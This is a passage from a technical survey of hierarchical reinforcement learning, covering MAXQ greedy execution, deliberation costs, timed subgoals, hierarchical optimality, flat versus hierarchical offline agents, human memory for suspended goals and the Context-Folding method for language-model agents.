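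Dietterich compared four learning programs over 100 training runs each. He tuned each program separately by trying nine schedules for reducing its random exploration, aiming to match the best policy he could write by hand.

| Program | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Worst of the four | Matches the best hierarchical policy after roughly 80,000 actions, then goes on to the optimal policy |
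| MAXQ-Q without abstraction | Better than Q-learning | Falls behind Q-learning |
| MAXQ-Q with abstraction | Better than Q-learning | Reaches the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 actions and stays there |
| MAXQ-Q with abstraction and greedy execution | Better than Q-learning, then drops for a while | Reaches the level of the best hierarchical policy sooner than the version without greedy execution, then goes on to the optimal policy |

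The stack helped the agent learn quickly but limited its final performance. Dietterich attributes this limit to the hierarchical policy's slow response when the passenger changes destination.

### Greedy execution

The fourth program removes this limit by gradually giving up the stack. In greedy execution, the program searches every path from Root down to a primitive action and adds up the values along each one. It carries out the action at the end of the path with the highest total, then starts again from Root. In the taxi task, it compares at most five paths in any state, four ending in moves and one in either a pickup or a putdown. When the passenger changes the destination to Y, Put can call only Navigate(Y), so the taxi turns at once.

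If the values are correct, greedy execution never makes the agent worse off. Let V^π(s) be the value of the hierarchical policy π, V^g(s) the value of the best path in state s, and V^g*(s) the value of choosing the best path again at every step. Dietterich proves that

V^π(s) ≤ V^g(s) ≤ V^g*(s)

The first inequality holds because the program's search includes the path that π would take. The second holds because V^g is calculated as if the agent returns to π after this choice, while a greedy agent can improve on π again at every later step. With a single level of subtasks, the method is equivalent to the interruption method of Sutton and colleagues. Neither method guarantees the optimal policy, because a better choice may exist that the hierarchy does not offer.

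Performance drops temporarily because the agent hasn't learned some of the values that greedy execution needs. Under normal execution, Put starts only after a pickup, so the agent rarely learns what a putdown is worth anywhere except at the four marked locations. A greedy agent needs that value in every square. Dietterich warns that an agent trained entirely with the stack and then switched to greedy execution would do badly. But if the agent is greedy from the start and keeps abandoning subtasks, it never learns at the higher levels how those subtasks end.

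To solve this, he limited how many actions the agent could take before control returned to Root. The limit started at 500 and fell by 10 with each trial until it reached 1, so the agent was fully greedy after about 50 trials. The agent kept exploring as the limit fell, which let it learn the missing values, and it had almost stopped exploring when the limit reached 1. The schedule did not require more exploration overall in this experiment.

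### The cost of choosing again

Comparing five paths is cheap, but other ways of choosing take much more computation. How often should an agent choose again? Suppose that each check costs as much as c steps, and that on a long errand there is a small probability h at each step that the errand becomes pointless. If the agent checks every k steps, it notices after (k − 1)/2 steps on average. As with the robot and the key, each step of delay wastes two, one in each direction. The expected loss per step is then about

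c/k + h(k − 1)

which is smallest when k = √(c/h). If a check costs a quarter of a step and h is 1/100, the agent should check every five steps. If the world changes four times as often, it should check about twice as often.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied whether an agent should finish its plan or stop to reconsider it. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes while the agent acts. They called an agent "bold" if it finishes a plan before reconsidering it and "cautious" if it reconsiders often. Their experiments showed that an agent can benefit from ignoring new options that conflict with what it is already doing.

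Jean Harb and colleagues, in *When Waiting is not an Option*, put the cost of reconsidering into the learning problem itself. Their agent pays a "deliberation cost" η each time an option ends and it has to choose again. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), so the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always ends after one step, about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9, and about 0.02η for one that continues with probability 0.99.

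The agent maximises its expected reward minus these costs. This adds η to the advantage in option-critic's rule for adjusting the termination probability β:

ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) (A(s′, o) + η)

The rule now raises an option's chance of ending only if switching would gain more than the margin η. The 0.01 that Bacon and colleagues added to the advantage has the same effect. Harb and colleagues note that the margin can also allow for errors in the value estimates, so it may be useful even when choosing carries no penalty.

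They tested the method on four Atari games. Without the cost, the probability of ending an option soon rose to 100% at every step. With it, options lasted longer, and in the maze-like game Amidar they ended mostly at intersections, where the agent had to pick a direction. The table gives the final scores for a version that counts only the immediate cost of ending an option, not the cost of later choices.

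| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A penalty of η = 0.02 gave the best score in every game. But a second version, which also counted the penalties for later choices, was much more erratic. In Asterix, it scored 700 with η = 0.01, 8,700 with η = 0.025 and 2,450 with η = 0.03. In Hero, it scored 0 with η = 0.005, worse than with no penalty. The right penalty also depends on the size of the game's rewards, because the same η matters less when values are large.

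### Dithering

Errors in the value estimates can make an agent switch back and forth between two options. Suppose a robot stands halfway between two equally good destinations and takes a step towards one of them. That destination is now one step closer and the other is one step further away, so their true values differ by 2 steps. If the robot's estimate for each destination has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 steps, the wrong one looks better about 32% of the time. If the robot switches only when the apparent gain exceeds 4 steps, the chance of a mistaken switch falls to about 8%.

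A robot that chooses its destination again at every step may never arrive if the errors in its estimates are fixed. The estimates in one square may favour the first destination and those in the next square the second, so the robot would walk back and forth between the two squares forever. Committing to either destination would get it out of the loop. If the errors were new at every step, they would only delay the robot.

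The margin also makes the robot ignore some real improvements. With a margin of 4, it would turn back for an open door during its first three steps towards the key. From the fourth step on, turning back saves at most 4 steps, so the robot would finish the errand. Choosing a fixed margin therefore requires weighing the errors it prevents against the improvements the robot would miss.

Ammoura and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with one that depends on what the agent would lose by switching. Their program learns to predict the penalty

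max(0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′))

where the inner maximum is over all options o′ other than the current one, o. If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the target penalty is 3. If the current option's value then drops to 6, the target is 0 and nothing discourages the agent from switching.

They tested this in Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 training episodes, they moved either the goal or the obstacles and continued training for another 250. They compared their method with a fixed cost and with a cost that shrinks the longer an option lasts. The results are averages over ten training runs.

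| Measure | Fixed cost | Cost based on duration | Cost based on the value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the first 250 episodes | 92.6% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Success in the first 10 episodes after the goal moved | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Success in all 250 episodes after the goal moved | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| Average steps per episode after the goal moved | 1,501 | 1,403 | 561 |
| Success in the first 10 episodes after the obstacles moved | 87% | 74% | 100% |

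The new method adapted best to both changes, although results right after the goal moved varied widely between runs. The comparison with the fixed cost is less convincing, because that cost was 0.02 in a game where reaching the goal earns 10,000 points and may have had little effect. Ammoura and colleagues also left out an agent with no switching cost, so the Pinball results can't show whether a penalty helped.

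The penalty used by Ammoura and colleagues also gives little protection against dithering. When two options are nearly equal, the target penalty is close to zero, but small errors are most likely to reverse the options' order. The program learns the penalty gradually, which may smooth out some of these errors. As Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge, gradual learning can also leave an outdated penalty in place for a while after the world changes.

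### Time limits

An agent can also limit how long it pursues a subgoal. This requires only a counter, so the agent doesn't have to evaluate its alternatives until time runs out.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses such limits in an agent with several levels of policies. Each level above the lowest chooses a state for the level below to reach, and the lowest level chooses primitive actions. Every level gets at most H attempts at its current goal. With three levels and H = 5, the lowest level has up to 5 actions to reach its subgoal. The middle level can choose up to 5 subgoals, so its own goal can last for up to 25 actions.

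A level also stops when the agent reaches that level's goal or the goal of any level above it. Like the journal version's MAXQ loop, this rule ends subgoals that are no longer needed because a larger goal is already met. The time limit ends attempts at subgoals that the agent can't reach. But if a better option appears, the agent has to wait until the current attempt ends, which can take longer at higher levels.

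Time limits cause problems during learning because an unskilled lower level often runs out of time before reaching its subgoal. Suppose the upper level sets state A as the subgoal, but the lower level is in state B when its limit of H actions runs out. The program stores the attempt as if B had been the subgoal. The upper level can then learn which subgoals are useful and which distances fit within H actions, without waiting for the lower level to improve.

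In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, Levy and colleagues found that agents with three levels did better than those with two, which did much better than those with one. The agents also outperformed HIRO, another hierarchical method, on three robot tasks. These comparisons measure the whole method, so they don't show how much the time limits contributed.

### Timed subgoals

A time limit works poorly for tasks in which the agent has to act at the right moment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) gives the example of returning a tennis ball. The upper level may find a sequence of racket positions that happens to meet the ball. But as the lower level learns to reach each position faster, the racket arrives too early and the sequence stops working. Levy and colleagues' method of relabelling subgoals doesn't solve this, because it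 accounts for where the racket ended up but not for where the ball was by then.

In Gürtler and colleagues' method, the upper level chooses both a subgoal g and a time Δt. The lower level stays in control for exactly Δt steps, even if it reaches g early. It earns a reward of 1 if it is close enough to g when the time runs out, and 0 otherwise. The upper level receives the task's rewards minus a fixed penalty for each subgoal it sets. Much like a deliberation cost, this penalty discourages it from setting subgoals too often.

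Gürtler and colleagues prove that this keeps the upper level's learning problem stable if the agent doesn't affect the moving parts of the world. The lower level's skill then has no effect on where the ball is likely to be after Δt steps. In tennis, the agent affects the ball, but only when the racket hits it. The upper level can learn to end a subgoal at that moment, so that the condition holds between hits.

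In three simulated tasks with moving parts, Gürtler and colleagues compared their method with a two-level version of Levy and colleagues' agent and with SAC, a standard learning method without a hierarchy.

| Task | Timed subgoals | Levy and colleagues' agent | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a moving platform in time to ride it later | About 86% success | About 40% success | No progress |
| Sail under a drawbridge just after it opens | Learns the right timing | Sets off too early and does worst | Sets off too early |
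| Return a tennis ball to a target area | About 40% success after 20 million steps | A few successes, then gets worse | Learns slowly |

Results on the platform and tennis tasks varied a lot between training runs. The method was competitive on four standard benchmarks, including some in which nothing moves by itself, so the timing didn't seem to hurt performance there.

Gürtler and colleagues also added a target time to each subgoal in Levy and colleagues' agent, but this version did worse than the original on the platform task. If it missed the time, it kept pursuing the subgoal until it had used up its remaining actions, even though it could no longer achieve it. Gürtler and colleagues' own agent, which uses timed subgoals, chooses a new subgoal as soon as the time is up. The two agents also represented time differently, one as time since the start of the episode and the other as time remaining,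 so the rule for ending a subgoal may not explain the whole difference in performance.

Timed subgoals don't help an agent react to surprises. If somebody opens the door just after the robot has given itself six steps to reach the key, the robot will still take all six. The method works in the tennis task because the upper level can predict when it will need control. It learned to set more subgoals around the time the racket hits the ball.

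## What commitment to subgoals costs in performance

Subtasks can make an agent's behaviour worse even when nothing unexpected happens, because each subtask's policy aims at its own subgoal and not at the whole task. How much the agent loses depends on the standard of comparison, and there are three:

- A globally optimal policy has the highest expected reward of all policies.
- A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest expected reward of all policies that the given hierarchy allows.
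- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for its own subgoal, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

### A room with two exits

Dietterich shows how the last two can differ. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and must reach a goal in the right one, and each move earns −1. Two doors connect the rooms. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and the subtask GotoGoal then takes it to the goal. The goal is 2 steps from the far side of the upper door and 6 from the far side of the lower one.

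Exit's best policy is to take the nearer door. Suppose the robot needs 3 steps to get through the upper door and 1 step to get through the lower one. It takes the lower door and reaches the goal in 7 steps, although going through the upper door would have taken 5. The upper door gives the shorter route unless the lower one is at least four steps nearer. The robot therefore loses three, two or one steps when the lower door is one, two or three steps nearer, respectively.

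This policy is recursively optimal, since neither subtask could reach its own subgoal faster, but it isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy allows a better overall policy in which Exit heads for the upper door. The problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, as in RGoal.

### Counting the reward after a subtask ends

The designer can fix the problem in this example with pseudo-rewards. If Exit receives −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for the lower one, the upper door totals −3 − 2 = −5 and the lower door totals −1 − 6 = −7, so the robot picks the upper door. The recursively optimal policy is now hierarchically optimal and, in this case, globally optimal too.

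To choose good pseudo-rewards for a subtask, the designer has to know what each way of ending it is worth, which is part of what the agent is supposed to learn. Dietterich describes two ways to avoid this. Dean and Lin (1995) started with guesses, solved the whole problem, used the resulting values to correct the guesses, and repeated. Their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. Parr's method prepares policies for a range of possible pseudo-rewards and can get as close to the hierarchical optimum as the designer likes, but it has to solve a long series of optimisation problems. Dietterich leaves the choice of pseudo-rewards to the programmer, who can also supply several copies of a subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let the agent learn which one to call.

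Pseudo-rewards also limit a subtask to one purpose. If another task has its goal near the lower door, the same pseudo-rewards will send the robot the wrong way.

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept hierarchical optimality by a different route, which adds a third term to the value of calling child a in subtask i:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a) + E(i, s, a)

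V and C are the same as in MAXQ, and E is the reward the agent expects after i ends. For the robot between the two doors, the terms are as follows.

| First move | V | C | E | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the upper door | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Towards the lower door | −1 | 0 | −6 | −1 | −7 |

However, E depends on which task called the subtask and on every fact that matters later, so the learner could lose the savings that MAXQ gets from ignoring details. Andre and Russell show that the learner can still ignore much of the state, and their method learned better policies faster on two variants of the taxi task. In *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012), the learner stores even less because it predicts how a subtask will end and looks up the value of that ending. It then needs to track only facts that the subtask can change and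 that matter to its parent. In the two rooms, the only such fact is which door the robot used, so two exit values are enough for the whole left room.

### The price of finishing at the locked door

Neither repair helps if the hierarchy rules out the best policy, as it does for the taxi whose passenger changes destination. The parcel robot has the same problem if it must finish the subgoal of getting through the door. It needs 6 steps if the door is unlocked and 18 if it has to fetch the key, so it averages 6 + 12p steps if the door is locked with probability p. If the robot may drop the subgoal and take the corridor instead, it averages 6 + 7p steps. The fixed corridor route always takes 10.

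| Probability that the door is locked | Must get through the door | May drop the subgoal | Fixed corridor route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 13 | 10 |

The fixed corridor route beats the rigid stack when the probability p that the door is locked exceeds 1/3, and it beats the flexible stack when p exceeds 4/7. Between these values, a stack is better than the fixed route only if the robot can drop a subgoal.

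The corridor helps because it avoids the door, though, and a robot with a stack can also take it if it knows p. Suppose the robot picks the better route at the start but must get through the door once it chooses the door. Its best result, the hierarchical optimum, is the smaller of 10 and 6 + 12p steps. The global optimum is the smaller of 10 and 6 + 7p. The difference is 5p up to p = 1/3, where it peaks at about 1.7 steps, and then shrinks to zero at p = 4/7. A good first choice therefore limits the loss from having to finish a subgoal. A robot that always tries the door first loses much more when the door is usually locked.

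The loss also depends on where the key is. If the key were within 3 steps of the door, fetching it would be the best response to the lock, and a rule against giving up would cause no loss.

### Kaelbling's landmark maze

*Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, 1993) describes HDG, a method that learns more efficiently but produces slightly longer paths. HDG divides the world into regions around landmarks. The agent heads for one landmark after another until it is in the same region as its goal, then chooses its moves to reach the goal itself. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, a section of a reinforcement learning survey, compares this to navigation in a harbour.

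Dietterich repeated the experiment with MAXQ on a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks, where each trial had a random start and goal. HDG chooses a landmark by adding three distances: from the agent to that landmark, from there through other landmarks to the one nearest the goal, and from the last landmark to the goal. In Dietterich's example, this gives 4 + 12 + 2 = 18 steps, although the goal is 10 steps away. The agent usually takes fewer steps than estimated, because it picks a new landmark whenever it enters another region and so rarely visits the ones it aims for.

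The main benefit is having fewer values to learn. Ordinary Q-learning must learn one for each combination of 100 positions, 100 goals and 4 moves.

| Method | Stored values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 40,000 |
| MAXQ without abstraction | 12,760 |
| MAXQ with safe abstraction | 12,361 |
| MAXQ with HDG's simplifications | 6,171 |
| HDG | 6,070 |

HDG's simplifications ignore the chance that a subtask ends somewhere other than its target. They were harmless in Dietterich's version because every move went where the agent intended, but with random moves they would make the values inexact.

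MAXQ-Q with abstraction learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning, but its paths were longer. Greedy execution, which chooses again from the top after every move, shortened trips by about one step on average, and ordinary Q-learning's trips were about one step shorter still. The agent lost about one step by finishing its subtasks and another because its values were still based on routes through landmarks. Two random squares in such a grid are 6.6 steps apart on average if nothing blocks the way, so two extra steps are a substantial loss. RGoal's maze showed the same trade-off between learning speed and final score.

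### Neural networks and exploration

A table needs a separate entry for every state, so a hierarchy that removes entries has an obvious benefit. The benefit is less clear for a neural network, which can generalise from one state to another. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated this using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while flat (non-hierarchical) agents made almost no progress.

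Nachum and colleagues studied hierarchical agents in which an upper policy chose a new subgoal or option every 10 steps, then varied this interval separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, it mattered mainly that the upper policy looked more than one step ahead. When agents collected experience, longer commitments tended to help in three of the four tasks and made no difference in the fourth. Agents that changed their subgoal at every step still often made some progress.

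They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on experience that was 70% its own and 30% from a hierarchical agent. The shadow agent roughly matched the hierarchical agent in every task except the simplest maze, where it did slightly worse. To do this, it also had to learn from the sum of several rewards at a time instead of one. The result suggests that hierarchy doesn't help mainly by making the policy easier to learn, since the shadow agent should then have done badly.

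Finally, they gave flat agents better ways to explore. In one method, the agent switched at random between a policy for the task and a policy for walking to random places. In the other, it switched among five policies for the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step, so persistence helped even without a hierarchy.

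Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. They limited this conclusion to their own tasks and designs, and didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent reuse skills in new tasks.

### Flat policies that learn from subgoals

In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores, so exploration can't explain why hierarchy succeeds there. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, looked for another explanation by studying HIQL, a hierarchical method for reaching goals. HIQL learns a single value function, an upper policy that proposes subgoals, and a lower policy that chooses actions to reach them.

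Nearby goals make it easier to tell good actions from bad ones. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Being one step closer raises the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by less than 0.0001 when it is 500 steps away. Errors in a learned value function can easily hide the smaller difference.

Zhou and Kao tested this by training a flat policy with estimates based on nearby subgoals. This policy succeeded 55% of the time in a large maze for a four-legged robot, compared with 16% for a flat policy without subgoals and 90% for HIQL. They traced the rest of the gap to the recordings, which contain many good actions for reaching a place a few steps away but far fewer for reaching a distant goal.

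Their own method, SAW, uses subgoals only in training:

1. It learns a value function V(s, g) for reaching goal g from state s.
2. It trains a helper policy to reach nearby goals.
3. It trains the final policy, which receives only the current state and the final goal. For each recorded state s, the program takes a state w that came a little later in the same recording. It then moves the final policy towards what the helper would do to reach w.

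The weight of each example in step 3 is

exp(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where β is a positive number that the designer sets. A subgoal that brings the agent closer to g therefore counts for more. The program also learns directly from recorded actions that look good for the final goal. When the agent acts, it has no current subgoal, so it has nothing to finish or abandon.

The table gives success rates on some of the 20 datasets. Zhou and Kao took the scores for the earlier methods from the paper that introduced the OGBench benchmark.

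| Task | Best earlier flat method | HIQL (hierarchical) | SAW (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 24% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 47% | 6% | 10% |

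HIQL far outperformed the earlier flat methods in the mazes without camera images, and SAW closed most of that gap. With the robot arm, at least one earlier flat method already beat HIQL. In the giant maze with camera images, the value function failed to train properly for both HIQL and SAW.

Results like these depend heavily on which flat method is used for comparison. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the flat method IQL never succeeded on two of the goals in the four-legged robot's giant maze, while versions of HIQL succeeded 25% to 54% of the time. SAW's lead over hierarchical methods didn't last. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 68% and 83% for two newer hierarchical methods in the humanoid's giant maze, and 86% for its own method, LAVL.

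### More data and longer tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether flat agents simply need more data by giving them up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were the humanoid's giant maze, moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and two puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons. None of the four standard flat methods solved all of these tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Much larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, didn't solve the problem either.

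Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks for two reasons, one of which concerns value estimates. An agent that corrects each estimate with the estimate for the next state can pass errors along a long chain. They demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A learner that looked 64 steps ahead had much smaller errors than one that looked a single step ahead, and its performance fell more slowly as the lock got longer. It needs a chain of only 64 corrections to cover a lock with 4,096 states.

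The other reason is that a policy usually has to take much less into account to reach a nearby subgoal than to reach a distant goal, where the best action can depend on the layout of the whole world. Park and colleagues tested the two explanations separately and together.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A flat agent learns values from several steps at a time | Large improvement on many tasks |
| An agent that imitates the recordings uses subgoals | Large improvement on other tasks, including some success with the eight cubes |
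| SHARSA, a new method, does both | The only approach with meaningful success on all four tasks |

This is good evidence that hierarchy can do more than improve exploration, since none of these agents explored. It also shows that looking several steps ahead can give a flat agent part of the benefit. No method mastered all four tasks, and more data sometimes made results worse.

However, the experiment provides little evidence in favour of commitment. SHARSA samples several subgoals from a model of the recordings, picks the one with the highest value, and chooses an action for reaching it. In the procedure Park and colleagues describe, the agent repeats these steps before every action, so it uses a hierarchy to choose what to do without ever having to finish a subgoal.

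Committing to a subgoal is risky if the upper policy makes mistakes. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) criticises the usual two-level design because the lower policy pursues even a bad subgoal and has no information about the final goal. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) instead trains one network to produce both actions and subgoals, and leaves open whether an explicit hierarchy is needed.

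The strongest recent result for a flat agent comes from Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. Their method, DCRL, splits a stretch of recorded behaviour in half again and again until each piece is a single step. It then learns the values from the shortest pieces upwards, using

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

where w is the midpoint between s and g. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step has a value of 0.99, two steps 0.99², and four steps 0.99⁴. A stretch of 1,024 steps needs only 10 rounds of combining, whereas learning one step at a time can need a chain of about 1,024 corrections. Since the recorded route may not be the shortest, the program also learns to join pieces of different recordings.

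DCRL averaged 64 on the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, compared with 55 for the best earlier method, flat or hierarchical. Its midpoints are subgoals in a sense, but DCRL uses them to organise learning, and the agent does not use them when it acts.

Other designs still depend on a hierarchy when they act. *HorizonFlow* (2026) plans a route of subgoals and uses a separate controller to follow it. In nine navigation tasks, removing the route planner reduced success more than replacing the controller with a simple imitation policy. But the flat version was cut down from a system designed around a hierarchy and had three training runs instead of eight, so the comparison doesn't show that the best flat agent would do as badly.

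*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) reports that practitioners still overwhelmingly prefer flat methods for reinforcement learning. It nevertheless uses a hierarchy for NetHack, a computer game that requires planning over very long periods. The upper policy chooses how to mix rewards that people defined in advance, and the lower policy acts on that mixture. The agent reached various parts of the game more consistently than any earlier agent.

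## What it takes to return to a suspended task

A robot running MAXQ or RGoal can return to a suspended goal with almost no extra work. Each stack entry is little more than a name, the program stores it exactly, and the subtask's policy needs only the current state to continue. People and language-model agents must also recover what they had found out, how far they had got, and what they meant to do next.

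### Goals in human memory

Psychologists used to assume that people's goals also come back intact. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, had a goal stack whose entries neither faded nor interfered with one another, so the model could finish a subgoal and resume the goal below it immediately and without error. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, trace this assumption to early research on problem solving. Those researchers wanted to know how people break problems down, so they postponed the question of memory by assuming that a suspended goal would be available when needed. Later psychologists treated this simplification as a fact about the mind.

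Some evidence already counted against the idea that people keep their goals on a stack. When a task leaves the order open, people don't reliably take up the most recent goal first, and they systematically forget certain kinds of goals. When a task does require the most recent goal first, they can often work out the order from what they see, much as the version of RGoal without a stack recomputes its next subgoal.

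Anderson and Douglass tested the stack in 2001 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move a large disc, they first have to clear away the smaller ones, so they keep suspending one goal to work on another. Hodgetts and Jones describe the results for 15-move problems in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*. People were slower at the points where they had to retrieve an earlier goal. The longer ago they had formed the goal, the longer they took and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. A perfect stack predicts none of these effects, but Anderson and Douglass reproduced them with a version of ACT-R that stored goals like any other memories. They concluded that people don't need a separate stack.

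In ACT-R, the activation of a memory rises each time a person uses it and then decays:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use, and d is usually 0.5. If a person has used a goal once, its activation falls by about 0.55 as the wait grows from 6 to 18 seconds. Rehearsal can make up for this. Using the goal three times instead of once just before setting it aside raises its activation by about 1.1, enough to offset a wait nine times as long.

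Altmann and Trafton also switched off ACT-R's stack and modelled goals using its ordinary memory. In their model, a person acts on whichever goal is most active. Old goals linger, and the strongest of them sets an "interference level" that the right goal has to exceed. A person therefore needs time to strengthen a new goal before it can guide behaviour, but strengthening it too much makes it harder to switch to the next one.

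A suspended goal needs a cue to get back above the interference level. The cue has to be present when the person suspends the goal, so that they can link the two, and again when they resume it. A locked door can be a cue for somebody who sees it when leaving to fetch the key and again on returning, but it doesn't help somebody who is holding the key in another room and has forgotten what it was for.

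### The cost of an interruption

Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interrupting Problem Solving*, measured how long people take to resume an interrupted plan. They used the Tower of London, a similar puzzle with discs of equal size, so any disc can go on any other. Fifteen students planned each solution before moving the discs. On 6 of the 25 problems, a list of moods replaced the puzzle after the third of six moves, and the students had to pick the mood that fitted them best. Picking one usually took about 5 seconds.

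| Situation | Average time to the next move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 4.07 seconds |
| After the interruption | 6.97 seconds |
| The same position, presented as a new problem | 9.04 seconds |

The students took about three seconds longer after an interruption, far more than the few tenths of a second that people usually need to switch tasks. But they were faster than with a new problem, so they seem to have recovered part of the old plan. The interruption had little effect on errors, with students needing extra moves in 37 of 90 interrupted problems and 35 of 90 uninterrupted ones.

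In a second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones hid the discs during the moves so that people couldn't make a new plan from the screen. Each interruption lasted 6.75 seconds and involved either the mood list or a harder question about the order of two letters. The 22 people in the analysis took longer to resume after the harder question. Hodgetts and Jones also conclude that early interruptions delay people more than late ones, but this is less certain. First moves were slower than third moves on average across interrupted and uninterrupted problems, but the delay added by an interruption didn't differ significantly between them.

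In their other study, Hodgetts and Jones compared interruptions of 6 and 18 seconds and found that people took longer to resume after the longer ones. More complex interruptions again had a larger effect. Decay over time can explain the effect of length. But Anderson and Douglass's model has no competition between goals, so it doesn't predict an effect of complexity. Altmann and Trafton's model does, because a complex task adds more goals that compete with the suspended one.

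### Branching and returning in Context-Folding

As long as everything fits in its context, a language model can still read exactly what it was doing before a subtask began. But the context has a maximum length, and longer contexts take more computation and make models reason less well. When an agent finishes a subtask, it or the program around it has to decide how much of the subtask's text to keep. An agent that read twenty web pages to find one date, for example, may never need the rest of their text again.

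Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, leave this decision to the agent. It works in a main thread and has two extra tools, "branch" and "return". A subtask goes as follows:

1. The agent calls "branch" with a short description of the subtask and detailed instructions for it.
2. It works on the subtask with the main thread still in its context, so it doesn't have to copy over what it already knows.
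3. When it has finished, it calls "return" with a message describing the outcome.
4. The program removes the steps in between from the context. The agent continues the main thread with only the message added.

The fourth step takes little computation. A language model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) it has processed. The program rolls this store back to the point where the branch began, so the model doesn't have to process the main thread again.

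Suppose an agent has taken ten actions a₁ to a₁₀, with observations o₁ to o₁₀. It opened one branch with a₂ and returned with a₄, then opened another with a₅ and returned with a₈. Its context now contains

a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄, a₅, o₈, a₉, o₉, a₁₀, o₁₀

where o₄ and o₈ carry the return messages. The observations o₂, o₃, o₅, o₆ and o₇ are gone, and so are the actions that closed the branches and those between. If the agent left an important fact out of a message, it has to find that fact again. Sun and colleagues also disable branching inside a branch, so the agent never has more than one suspended task.

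### Training an agent to fold

Sun and colleagues train the agent by having it attempt each task eight times. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Ordinary training of this kind, known as GRPO, makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt did better than the group's average and less likely if it did worse.

This reward wasn't enough to teach good folding. Agents did too much work in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next one in the same branch. Sun and colleagues therefore added a penalty Q to particular tokens, in a method they call FoldGRPO:

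- Q = −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half of the context limit, except in turns that open a branch;
- Q = −0.2 for all tokens in a branch that strays from its instructions, as judged by another language model;
- Q = −1 for tokens in a turn where a tool call fails.

The score for each token is

[clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)] / std(R)

where "clip" replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If four of the eight attempts succeed, both are 0.5.

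| Tokens | R + Q after clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, no penalty | 1 | +1 |
| Successful attempt, branch that strays | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Successful attempt, main thread too long | 0 | −1 |
| Failed attempt, with or without penalties | 0 | −1 |

The penalties therefore affect only successful attempts. A failed attempt gets the same score however well or badly the agent managed its context.

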